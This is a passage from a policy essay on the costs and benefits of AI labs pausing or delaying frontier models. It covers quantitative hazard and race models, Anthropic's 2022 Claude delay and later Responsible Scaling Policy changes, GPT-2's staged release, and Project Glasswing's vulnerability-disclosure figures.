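times its usual rate. Giving safety all of the compute, 20 times its usual share, therefore makes knowledge grow only about 2.7 times as fast. The first 0.5 stands for learning that needs no dedicated compute, such as what a lab finds out by studying the models its customers use.

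The hazard is the rate at which catastrophe threatens, per month:

hazard = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*)*F*′]e^(−*S*).

Here *F*′ is the speed at which capability is rising. Gan calls *h*(*F*) the state hazard, the danger of operating a model of a given capability for a month. He calls *k*(*F*) the step hazard, the danger of advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. The step hazard applies to each unit of capability gained, so it adds more danger per month when capability rises faster. Safety knowledge reduces both hazards in the same proportion. Adding about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) to *S* halves them.

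State hazard and step hazard respond differently to a slowdown. If the lab has no safety knowledge, its total hazard over the whole period is

∫*h*(*F*)*t*′(*F*)d*F* + ∫*k*(*F*)d*F*,

where *t*′(*F*) is the time the lab spends per unit of capability. Going more slowly increases the first term, because the lab operates each model for longer. It does not change the second, because the lab still has to take all the same steps. So slowing down without learning anything makes catastrophe more likely. In one of Gan's examples, the lab cuts capability research to 7.7 per cent of its compute and takes 30 months instead of 18. If safety research achieves nothing, the probability of catastrophe rises by 5.4 percentage points.

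In Gan's model, the danger depends on how capable the lab's best AI is, and selling that AI does not increase the danger. A lab that delayed a general release but continued its research at full speed would be just as likely to lose control. Gan's results therefore apply to delays in developing stronger AI and have little bearing on misuse by customers.

### What a year's pause buys

Hazards add up over time, and a total hazard of *H* gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−*H*). In Gan's example, the total at full speed is 1.386, so the probability is 75 per cent. In a second case, the lab stops advancing capability for the first 12 months, keeps 5 per cent of its compute on safety, and then follows the full-speed path. Gan assumes that the lab's compute doesn't grow during the pause.

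1. The lab gains 0.0861 of safety knowledge a month, or 1.033 over the year. This multiplies all later hazard by e^(−1.033), which is 0.356, and reduces the total from 1.386 to 0.493.
2. The lab is still operating its first model during the pause. That model's state hazard starts at 0.00235 a month and falls as knowledge grows, adding 0.018 over the year.
3. The new total is about 0.511, which gives a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe.

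Waiting adds little risk here because the first model is not very dangerous. The result depends much more on how productive safety research is. The following results use the same formula with different values for productivity, keeping the risk at full speed at 75 per cent.

| Productivity of safety research | Later hazard multiplied by | Hazard added by waiting | Chance of catastrophe after the pause |
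|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.028 | 76% |
| A quarter of Gan's figure | 0.772 | 0.025 | 67% |
| Half of Gan's figure | 0.596 | 0.022 | 57% |
| Gan's figure | 0.356 | 0.018 | 40% |
| Twice Gan's figure | 0.127 | 0.012 | 17% |

The 40 per cent is an input to Gan's model, taken from the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts about AI. The group judged that full-speed development would carry a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, and that a government cap on each company's risk, as estimated by outside assessors, would reduce the chance to about 40 per cent. Gan treated such a cap as equivalent to a year's pause and calculated how productive safety research would have to be to produce the same reduction. The result, 0.0861 a month, is therefore the group's guess and Gan's assumption of equivalence expressed in different units.

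The 18 months and the permitted year of delay are also the AI Futures Project's judgements. Gan says that none of these figures are measurements and that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard. He also notes that other people expect much less danger. In surveys of AI researchers, the median estimates have been between 5 and 10 per cent. If the risk at full speed were 10 per cent and a year's pause reduced the hazard in the same proportion, the risk would fall to about 4 per cent. That is still a large improvement, but the disadvantages of a pause could outweigh a reduction of 6 percentage points much more easily than one of 35.

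Gan's model is more useful for comparing ways to use a delay. In a version where compute keeps growing, a year's pause in which the lab moves its capability compute to safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 20 per cent. If the lab instead uses all of its compute to serve customers during the pause, the chance falls only to about 63 per cent. Moving some compute from customers to safety, without delaying development, reduces it to about 46 per cent. The exact figures depend on the same guesses as before, but they support the fairly robust conclusion that a company gives up much of the benefit of pausing training if it uses the spare chips to sell more of its existing models.

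### Learning first and then catching up with the plan

Gan's main proposal is for the lab to "learn, then replay". It exploits the growth of compute.

1. For 12 months the lab gives all of its compute to safety research and does not advance capability. Its compute quadruples in that time.
2. It then follows its original development plan, a year late. The plan needs the same amount of compute as before, but this is now only an eighth of the total instead of half.
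3. The lab gives the other seven-eighths to safety research until the end of the period, 30 months after the start.

Gan uses the plan to test whether a government could promise to limit both danger and delay. He sets the hazard limit at 0.0492 a month, or nearly a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe in any month at the limit. Because of the lead over rivals, no stage of development may arrive more than a year late.

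With no safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 2.82 a month, about 57 times the limit. Reducing it to the limit takes about 4.05 units of knowledge (the natural logarithm of 57). A lab doing only safety research would gain 0.236 units a month at Gan's assumed productivity, so it would need at least 17.2 of its 30 months. If research were less than 57 per cent as productive as he assumes, 30 months would be too short, and no plan could keep both promises. "Learn, then replay" keeps them if research is at least 69 per cent as productive. Gan does not know whether any plan would work between 57 and 69 per cent.

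The plan leaves a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe if research is as productive as Gan assumes, and an 8 per cent chance if it is only 69 per cent as productive. But customers get no service for 30 months, and Gan estimates that they lose 13 per cent of the value they would have received over five years. The loss looks small because compute and quality grow so fast that most of the value comes in the later years.

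A company would find this harder to accept than the 13 per cent suggests. The plan would leave it without revenue for ten quarters, and even Anthropic's cash would run out after a little over seven. The plan also relies on compute quadrupling every year, which Gan assumes without modelling who pays for it. Unless a government or very patient investors paid, a lab that tried this would probably not have the compute it needed for the replay.

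Gan describes a version in which customers lose less value, meant for a regulator who is confident that research is at least as productive as Gan assumes. The lab studies safety for 7.5 months, then gives 21 per cent of its compute to capability, 40 per cent to safety and 39 per cent to customers. Customers lose 4.1 per cent of the value over five years, but about half of the value over the first two. This version leaves an 8 per cent chance of catastrophe. Better evidence about research productivity would therefore be valuable, since a regulator could use it to judge whether this plan was safe enough.

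### When a later pause is better

In Gan's main example the best time to pause is immediately. Suppose a month of research adds *m* to safety knowledge, *A* is the total hazard still to come, and *w* is the monthly hazard of standing still. If the lab goes back to exactly the same path after a short pause, each month of pause reduces the total hazard by about

*mA* − *w*.

The net benefit of pausing is 0.0861 × 1.386 − 0.00235, or about 0.117, at the start. It then falls because the lab operates a more dangerous model while it waits, and there is less future hazard for new knowledge to reduce. With the usual share of compute on safety, it becomes negative just before month 16, so pausing after that does more harm than good.

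Two changes to the assumptions can make a later pause better. Research may become more productive as models improve, as Amodei argues. Knowledge gained from weak models may also be less useful for strong ones, as Mowshowitz's doubts suggest. Gan shows that, in general, a later pause is better if the extra protection it gives afterwards exceeds the protection lost by waiting plus any extra danger during the pause. He compares four cases, with a 12-month pause in which the lab moves its capability compute to safety.

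| Change in research productivity over the period | Early knowledge that remains useful at the end | Best month to start | Chance of catastrophe if the lab pauses at once | Chance if it pauses in the best month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Triples | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| None | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Triples | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

In this example, Amodei's argument does not justify waiting on its own. Even if research becomes three times as productive, an immediate pause is still best unless early knowledge also loses value. When both happen, waiting nine months to pause reduces the chance of catastrophe by only about 3 percentage points. Whether early knowledge lasts matters far more than when the pause starts, because losing half of that knowledge roughly doubles the risk after an immediate pause.

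These results depend on how fast AI develops. If the whole period takes 36 months instead of 18 and half of early knowledge loses its value, the best time to start moves from month 2 to month 21, even with no change in productivity. Waiting that long still gains only about 1 percentage point.

Gan's main example may also undervalue late safety research, because it assumes that AI will make capability research ten times as fast but won't speed up safety research at all. Tripling the productivity of safety research only partly corrects this. If AI could do most safety research, productivity might much more than triple, and a late pause would look better than it does in the table. But researchers would have to check the work of models whose alignment was in doubt, and checking may be slow.

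A plan to stop at the last moment is also hard to time. In Gan's example, three-quarters of the danger at full speed comes in the last three months. Using the assumptions in the last row of the table, he calculates when the lab could start a pause without ever exceeding a monthly limit on hazard. No starting date works if the limit is 0.0492. If the limit is about three times as loose, the lab has to start between month 13.5 and month 15.8, because it wouldn't learn enough to protect the final models if it started sooner and would already have exceeded the limit if it started later. A developer following the strategy that Grace describes would have about ten weeks in which to stop, and would have to recognise that window without being able to measure the hazard.

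The timing also matters because compute keeps growing during a pause, so the lab can develop faster afterwards. Gan finds that a 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if the lab learns nothing, because faster development means it spends less time operating each of the later, more dangerous models. If the pause starts after about month 13, it raises the risk instead.

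This result depends on the assumption that a given amount of progress is no more dangerous when it happens quickly. Many people who worry about AI would reject that, since developers have less time to notice problems when each model quickly follows the last. "Learn, then replay" avoids most of this problem because the lab returns to its original pace and uses the extra compute for safety.

### What people lose while they wait

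Gan reports the risk and the loss to customers separately and does not say how to weigh them against each other. Two other authors have tried to weigh the benefits of AI against its dangers.

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones models a society deciding how long to use AI that makes incomes grow by 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent chance of human extinction each year. He assumes that a year of life is initially worth six times what an average person consumes in a year. As people get richer, they have more to lose and less need for extra income, so this ratio rises. They should stop using AI when the ratio reaches ten, which is the growth rate divided by the risk.

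In Jones's model, how long society should keep using AI despite the risk of extinction depends on how much people benefit from getting richer. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to their wellbeing, the value of a year of life after *T* years is 6 + 0.1*T* times annual consumption. Society should stop when this reaches ten, which happens after 40 years, with a chance of extinction of about 33 per cent. Under a standard alternative in which wellbeing levels off faster, society should stop after four and a half years and accept a risk of only about 4 per cent. Jones also finds that people should accept more risk if AI would help them live longer, because extra years of life don't lose their value as quickly as extra income does. Safety research does not reduce the danger in this simple model, so we can use it to estimate how much would be lost by a delay, but not to decide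 when the research should take place.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers the interests of people alive now, chiefly their interest in living longer. Superintelligence might cure most diseases and greatly slow ageing, so people who die during a delay lose a chance at a much longer life. Under many assumptions, he favours moving quickly to the point where superintelligence is possible, then pausing briefly before fully deploying it. Gan notes that a later pause can be worth more in Bostrom's model, and that Bostrom also includes the build-up of unused compute among the ways a pause could backfire.

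About 0.75 per cent of the world's population dies each year. If safe superintelligence would give everyone else a very long life, delaying it by a year would lose roughly 0.75 per cent of the total benefit. The delay is worthwhile if it raises the chance of survival by more than that proportion. If the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent, the year would have to reduce it to about 19.4 per cent or less. Anyone who also cares about future generations should accept a smaller reduction, since those generations would lose far more from extinction than from a year's delay.

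Gan's 12-month pause is easily worthwhile even when counting only people now alive. If the risk at full speed is 75 per cent, the pause is worthwhile as long as safety research is at least about a fortieth as productive as he assumes. If the risk is 5 per cent, research has to be at least a little over a sixth as productive. These thresholds apply to a pause at the beginning, when the lab's model is still fairly safe to operate, and assume that the lab returns to its original path afterwards.

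## What rivals do while one company waits

Gan's model contains only one lab, so nobody can overtake it during a pause. Real developers have competitors, who may ignore a delay, exploit it or join it. The best-known case of such a delay is Anthropic's decision in 2022 not to release its first chatbot.

### The first Claude

Anthropic finished training Claude in the summer of 2022. Perrigo reports that Amodei wanted to avoid triggering a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems, so the company kept Claude for internal safety testing. OpenAI launched ChatGPT at the end of November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March.

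Amodei discussed the decision in a 2026 podcast interview, which NDTV reported. He said a couple of other companies could also see how powerful the new models were, and Anthropic had feared an arms race that would leave it too little time to build them safely. That reason for waiting no longer applied once ChatGPT had started the race. He thought "probably the world gained a few months", and that Anthropic had probably given up the lead in consumer AI.

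His estimate fits the dates, because ChatGPT appeared about three months after Anthropic decided to wait. But three months is closer to an upper limit than a best guess, because a chatbot from a little-known company might not have caused as much excitement that summer as ChatGPT did in November.

OpenAI was also holding back a model. It was still testing GPT-4 when it set off the race by releasing ChatGPT, which ran on the older GPT-3.5. Holding back the best models didn't prevent a race, because a weaker one was enough to start it.

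Some people in AI safety have suggested that Claude hastened ChatGPT before Claude was released, because OpenAI's staff heard about it or saw a demonstration. Nobody has verified this, and one person who raised it gave it only about a 30 per cent chance of being true. If it is true, delaying Claude's release gained less time than Amodei thinks, and a company that wants its model to have no effect on rivals has to keep it secret as well as unreleased.

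People also disagree about whether Anthropic had promised not to push the frontier forward. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, reportedly believed it had such a policy. The pseudonymous writer Gwern discussed the matter with Amodei in October 2022 and came away thinking that Anthropic would build the strongest models for research but sell only second-best ones. Some employees have since said this was never an explicit commitment. Anthropic's behaviour matched the supposed policy at first, but Claude 3, released in March 2024, was by some measures the most capable publicly available model. Whatever Amodei meant, rivals could not rely on the supposed promise because nobody had written it down.

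The episode shows that a company can give up a large commercial opportunity for safety. It also made many people in AI safety trust Anthropic more than its competitors. But it is weak evidence that waiting made Claude safer, because neither Amodei's account nor Perrigo's mentions a fault that the extra testing removed.

### How much time a hold can gain

If rivals carry on exactly as before, a leader with a lead of *L* months that holds a model for *m* months delays the new capability by at most

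min(*m*, *L*),

the smaller of the two numbers. Anthropic waited more than six months with Claude, but its lead turned out to be about three, so the rest of the wait could not delay the arrival of capable chatbots. A company that is level with its rivals has an *L* of zero. It can make its own model safer by waiting, but it can't delay the frontier.

Rivals often do take notice, which changes the calculation in several ways.

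Rivals can copy a released model by training their own model on its answers, which is called distillation, or by learning from its success which approach works. Suppose they would need 12 months to match the leader independently, but only 4 months with a released model to learn from. They would catch up in month 4 if the leader released at once, and in month 10 if it held the model for 6 months. Holding the model would therefore delay rivals as well as customers, provided that the leader kept it secret.

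Rivals can also change speed during the hold. If a company with a lead of *L* months holds its release for *m* months, and rivals work at *v* times their normal pace, the public waits at most min(*m*, *L*/*v*) months. With a three-month lead and a six-month hold, the wait is up to three months if rivals keep their pace. It falls to two if they see a chance to overtake and work 50 per cent faster, and rises to the full six if they slow to half speed. So the reaction of rivals can matter more than the length of the hold.

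A launch may also speed up later research, as ChatGPT's did by attracting investment. Suppose a launch makes all later research 20 per cent faster. If the company holds the model for six months, research continues at the old speed during that time, so each later milestone arrives one month later than it would have. That gain is small compared with the hold, but it applies to every later model.

Before launching GPT-4, OpenAI feared that racing would lower safety standards, spread bad norms and bring advanced AI sooner. Its *GPT-4 System Card* gives this as one reason for the company's six months of safety work. OpenAI recruited expert forecasters to predict how different launch plans would affect measurable signs of acceleration. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce acceleration, and so would a quieter publicity campaign than GPT-3's.

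This finding is more credible because OpenAI published it even though it counted against the launch date. But OpenAI called its methods experimental and gave no figures, so the predicted reduction could have been large or trivial. It launched GPT-4 without the further delay, so nobody could check the prediction. OpenAI had also learned from recent launches that keeping publicity low-key does little when a new ability is easy for anyone to try. A separate analysis concluded that GPT-4's main international effect would probably be to increase demand for competing products in other countries.

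### How long the leads are

The lead among American companies has changed several times. Claude 3 outperformed GPT-4 a year after GPT-4's launch. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) reports that in December 2025, after Google's Gemini had overtaken ChatGPT on important tests, Altman declared a "Code Red" inside OpenAI and moved resources away from planned products. These comparisons cover only released models, so a company that keeps its best model private may be further ahead than it looks, as OpenAI was in late 2022.

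Freely downloadable models trail closed ones by about four months, as Yeni Şafak reported in its coverage of Anthropic's share sale. Chinese companies make many of the best downloadable models, so China is probably no further behind than that on released models. But the four-month figure measures how quickly followers catch up after a release, when they can copy. If they stay close by copying, they would need longer to match a model that its developer kept secret.

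The difference matters a lot for proposals such as the one-year pause in Gan's main example. If foreign developers could independently match American ones in four months, a one-year pause by American companies alone would last three times as long as the American lead. But if the foreign developers depend on copying, the pause would slow them too.

Automated AI research may also make short delays matter more. Samuel Hammond, a policy researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, expects it to make as much progress in a day as used to take three to six months. This forecast is speculative, but if it were even roughly right, a lead of a few weeks could be enormous, and a company that paused for those weeks would give up far more than Anthropic did in 2022.

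### Why competitors cut safety

Rivals affect how carefully a company works as well as how long it can wait. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

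A team can therefore win by being more skilled or more reckless. If μ is small, the teams differ little in skill, so recklessness matters more.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it, since the winner's AI works with probability *s* and success is worth *e* more when it is the team's own. The team also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of races that it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/μ = 1/*n*, so each team chooses

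*s* = μ/(*en*),

or full safety if that number is above 1. More teams and more enmity both make everyone less careful.

The table uses the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with μ set to 1, which means that a team gains as much by taking no safety precautions at all as it would by going from the lowest skill level to the highest.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if nobody knows any team's capability | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if everybody knows everyone's |
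|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams know neither their own capability nor anyone else's. A team that learns it is weak has little hope of winning except by taking risks. When everybody's capability is known, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead over the second team, so the closer its rival is, the more it cuts corners.

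Sharing information can still be safer than keeping it private, as the table shows when enmity is 0.5. When enmity is 1 and skill matters more, keeping it private is safer. For example, with two teams and μ at 2, the risk is 33 per cent if each team knows only its own capability and 42 per cent if both teams know both capabilities.

This model has no dates, but it suggests a drawback of waiting that min(*m*, *L*) leaves out. A leader that uses its lead to delay now has less of it for caution later, when its AI systems may be more dangerous. The model also exaggerates the conflict between safety and success, because in it every unit of safety reduces capability by one unit. Training with human feedback made AI models both safer and more useful, so real companies have some reason to do safety work even in a race.

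Qi models the release dates of two competing companies. Both improve their models over time, and the first to release takes the larger share of the market. Suppose a model's shortfall from perfect quality shrinks by about 63 per cent a year, the companies discount future profits at 10 per cent a year, and the first to release gets 60 per cent of the market. By Qi's formulas, a company without rivals would wait about 29 months, but with a rival the first release comes in under nine months, even though the advantage of being first is fairly modest.

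Qi finds that a government would make things worse by requiring companies to wait a fixed period after they declare a model finished, if the model is frozen during the wait. In the same example, a compulsory six-month wait would lead companies to declare their models finished after less than three months and release them on the same date as before. Quality at release would fall from 51 per cent of the maximum to 20 per cent. A minimum standard avoids this, because a company cannot meet it by stopping work early.

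Qi's paper is a preliminary draft that has not been peer reviewed, and its result about waiting depends heavily on the assumption that a model does not improve while the company waits. A company that holds a model to do safety work keeps improving it, so the result does not count against that kind of delay. Qi also assumes that better models are always less harmful. That is reasonable for ordinary faults, but abilities such as hacking become more dangerous as models get better.

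### Whom a withheld model delays

Attackers, like rival companies, might obtain a similar model elsewhere. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) asks whether keeping an open-weight model private slows attackers more than defenders. A foreign intelligence agency may be able to steal a model, distil one or use a foreign equivalent, but a volunteer who maintains widely used software probably can't.

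In Commey's main example, which uses illustrative figures, skilled attackers need an average of 1.05 years to obtain an adequate substitute, and defenders need 1.43. If each group's chance of success stays constant over time, the expected share of a group still without a substitute after *t* years is e^(−λ*t*), where λ is 1 divided by the group's average time. After a year, about 39 per cent of the skilled attackers and 50 per cent of the defenders would still have no substitute. An immediate release would therefore help a larger share of the defenders than of the attackers.

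This does not settle the matter, because a release also equips casual wrongdoers, who would rarely find a substitute on their own. An attacker may also get more out of the same model than a defender does, and a developer can't recall a model once it has been downloaded. If defenders found substitutes faster than attackers, withholding a model would mostly delay attackers. In one of Commey's counterexamples, skilled attackers need an average of five years to find a substitute and defenders need eight months, so within a year a release adds 3.7 times as much capability to attackers as to defenders.

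Commey compares four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions.

| Policy | Share of combinations in which it was best |
|---|---|
| Immediate open release with safeguards | 44% |
| Selected defenders first, then open release | 31% |
| Permanent control by the developer | 18% |
| Immediate open release with few restrictions | 7% |

The shares are not probabilities, and they depend on the range of assumptions. Permanent control came out best in 8 per cent of cases when Commey narrowed that range and in 32 per cent when Commey widened it. A developer should estimate separately how long each group would take to find a substitute. A long hold looks better if the main worry is casual misuse and worse if it is a government that already has an equivalent model.

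### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic promised in its September 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy that if a model became capable enough to be seriously dangerous, the company would put specified safeguards in place or pause training and deployment until it could. In February 2026, it replaced the policy with a version that omitted this promise.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, it had become hard to tell when a model crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models appeared before such studies finished. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company alone might not be able to build the safeguards needed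 for stronger models. The research organisation RAND had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

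Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances, which its *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets out in an appendix. These circumstances mostly involve "highly capable" models, which the February version defined as models that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

| What Anthropic knows about its competitors | What it promises |
|---|---|
| None will soon have a highly capable model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until its lead is no longer significant |
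| All those that have or will soon have one can argue strongly that it is safe | To match their overall safety, and delay until it does |
| One has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The table leaves out the most worrying case, in which a careless competitor is level with Anthropic or ahead of it. Anthropic promises no delay in that case. This follows from the formula min(*m*, *L*), since a company with no lead cannot delay the frontier by waiting. But waiting would still keep an additional dangerous model out of use, and it might influence other companies. Anthropic also does not define a significant lead in months, and it admits that it often won't have enough information to know which situation it is in.

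In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund write that they first reacted badly to the new policy but came to prefer it, on balance, to a promise that Anthropic would not follow in practice. They point out that the old promise already had an escape clause, which the 2023 version limited to extreme emergencies. The second version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions whenever a competitor was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because that could trigger a very expensive pause.

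Williams and Freund still see losses. A pause would have shown governments that Anthropic took the danger seriously, which admitting high risk in a published report will not do nearly as well. Other companies had modelled their policies on Anthropic's and might use the change to its policy as an excuse to weaken their own. They also argue that if the problem is one of collective action, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

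The argument about rivals is reasonable but largely untested. Anthropic itself says the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". The evidence on how rivals respond to restraint is mildly encouraging. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first one, and nine other companies have followed. But writing a policy is much easier than delaying a product, so this doesn't show that they would have joined a pause. Anthropic delayed training in November 2026 without any promise requiring it to, which suggests the promise mattered less to its behaviour than critics feared.

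### Attempts to slow down together

If every leading company waits, none loses its place, but getting them all to agree is difficult. Amodei compared the situation in 2022 to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, even though both would do better if they both cooperated.

Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher formerly at OpenAI, argued in August 2026 that the comparison no longer held. He thought AI had become so dangerous that a lab should stop capabilities research even if nobody else did, and that one lab stopping would make it easier for others to follow. The disagreement is partly about how large the danger is, because a company that expects to cause a disaster by continuing gains nothing from winning the race. Mowshowitz was not persuaded that things had reached that point, but said he was much less confident than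 he had been two weeks earlier.

Employees of the leading AI companies took a more moderate position in an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked for the means to slow development if it later began to accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control it, rather than for an immediate pause. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy who also signed, said the slowdown he had in mind would be temporary and would still leave progress faster than it was at the time.

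The letter is evidence that people developing AI are also concerned about racing. But it did not create any way to slow down, and a company could support it without delaying anything. Somebody would still have to decide when development was too fast, measure its speed and check that nobody was cheating.

To fill some of these gaps, Hammond has proposed an agreement modelled on section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the government approve cooperation between competitors and shield it from antitrust claims. That protection matters because American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to restrict supply together, and an agreement to delay new models might appear to do that. The companies would share safety practices, report accidents, pay for independent testing and follow a procedure for coordinated delays. Hammond leaves China for later, which is a serious omission if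 Chinese developers are only a few months behind, but less serious if they got that close by copying American models.

Voluntary agreements have a poor record under commercial pressure. In 2024 Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a think tank, told Perrigo that the companies' safety commitments "could easily fall by the wayside to the profit motive" and that governments needed to set the rules. Less than two years later Anthropic dropped its central promise. In August 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to Altman, Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg to demand a pause. He quoted Anthropic's promise and similar ones from OpenAI and Meta, and said the Senate would act if they did not.

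A binding law would solve the problem of companies changing their minds, at least within one country, but it would be hard to write. Qi notes that the European Union has struggled to define the technical standards its AI Act requires, and that companies can release models earlier in places without such rules. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have imposed safety requirements on frontier developers, and the state's replacement law only requires them to disclose information. Anthropic writes in its current policy that it would probably be best for outside bodies to judge the safety arguments of all relevant frontier developers, with similar standards in different countries.

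Critics object that such rules would protect the companies already ahead. Perrigo reports that some accused Anthropic of seeking rules that favour big technology companies, and that Amodei flatly denied it. The objection has some force, because a large company can afford lawyers and testers more easily than a new one, and a rule that froze every company at its present capability would keep the leaders ahead.

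The race models make the objection harder to judge, because fewer competitors usually means less danger in these models. Qi finds that each additional company makes an early release more tempting, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge. Neither model includes the harm that a few dominant companies could do by raising prices or gaining political power. A rule's design also affects whom it favours. If a safety standard applies only above a high level of capability, the leaders have to meet it first and their smaller rivals have more time to catch up. Anthropic suggests such a threshold when it says that smaller developers should be spared unnecessary burdens.

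## Limited release: giving defenders a head start

A limited release can reduce harm without making the model safer. If the selected organisations find and repair weaknesses in their own systems, the model can do less damage when the public gets it. Security researchers already treat individual software flaws this way, usually telling the software's maker privately and waiting about 90 days before publishing the details.

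A head start helps only if defenders finish their repairs before attackers get a comparable model, whether from a rival or by theft. The developer has to choose recipients who can make the repairs and will not leak the model. The weakness also has to be one that people can fix in time. A programmer may fix a flaw in a web browser within two weeks, but nobody can fix the human body's vulnerability to a new virus that quickly.

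### GPT-2 in four stages

OpenAI tried a gradual release in 2019 with GPT-2, which could write several fairly convincing paragraphs. The company feared that people would use the largest version to produce fake news, spam and abuse, so it published the smallest version first.

| Date in 2019 | Size of the version published |
|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters |
| May | 355 million |
| August | 774 million |
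| November | 1.5 billion |

OpenAI and several university groups studied GPT-2 in the meantime, and *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) describes the results. In a Cornell survey, readers gave text from the largest version a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the second largest and 6.07 for the third. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extra training could make the model write extremist propaganda. OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95 per cent of the largest version's text, but did not consider this accurate enough to rely on alone.

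The last stage gained very little time. In August two recent graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own copy of the largest version, trained with about $50,000 of computing. OpenAI released the original about eleven weeks later. By then it had heard from more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2. The second-largest version was already public, and readers found its output almost as credible.

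OpenAI saw people discussing misuse of GPT-2 online but found no strong evidence of actual misuse. This may mean that the danger was small, or that OpenAI could not see most of what people did with the model on their own computers. GPT-2 was also a poor test of giving defenders a head start, because they had almost nothing to repair.

### Who received Claude Mythos Preview

Software flaws suit this approach much better. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said that it did not plan to put the model on general sale. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Within weeks it had found thousands of serious ones, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in an operating system known for its security.

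Project Glasswing was Anthropic's programme for sharing the model with defenders. It began with 11 partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software. In June the project added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and health care, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

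Two hundred organisations is a small fraction of the hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals that Anthropic expected would eventually need such tools. But a repair to a browser or an operating system protects everyone who installs it, so a few well-chosen recipients can protect many users. The choice of recipients was weakest for software that volunteers maintain in their spare time. Anthropic tried to cover some of that software by scanning more than 1,000 open-source projects itself and reporting what it found.

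A misconfigured system also exposed a draft of Anthropic's announcement before the launch, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. Nobody could use the draft to attack anything, but it showed competitors what was possible. The mistake was awkward for Anthropic because its plan depended on keeping the model itself from leaking.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

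By 22 May, Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic's update on *Project Glasswing* (2026) did not give the total number they had fixed. Mozilla had the best individual result, fixing 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

Better public figures exist for open-source software, but they are less encouraging. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) reproduces the company's count for 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) gives the count for 2 November. Both counts include flaws found by other Claude models.

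| Open-source flaws | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be repaired | 97 | 629 |
| Share known to be repaired | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be repaired | 1,499 | 4,458 |

By November maintainers had repaired over six times as many flaws as they had by May, but the number still waiting had tripled. In May Anthropic could reasonably say that the usual 90 days had not yet passed. By November they had long passed for every flaw in the May column, and maintainers had fixed under 40 per cent of those flaws, even if all 629 repairs were to them.

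The counts have errors in both directions. Maintainers sometimes repair a flaw without announcing it. Some of the reports are false alarms, since Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 without having an outside firm check them first. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) also defines a flaw as patched once a repair exists, but users are not safe until they install it.

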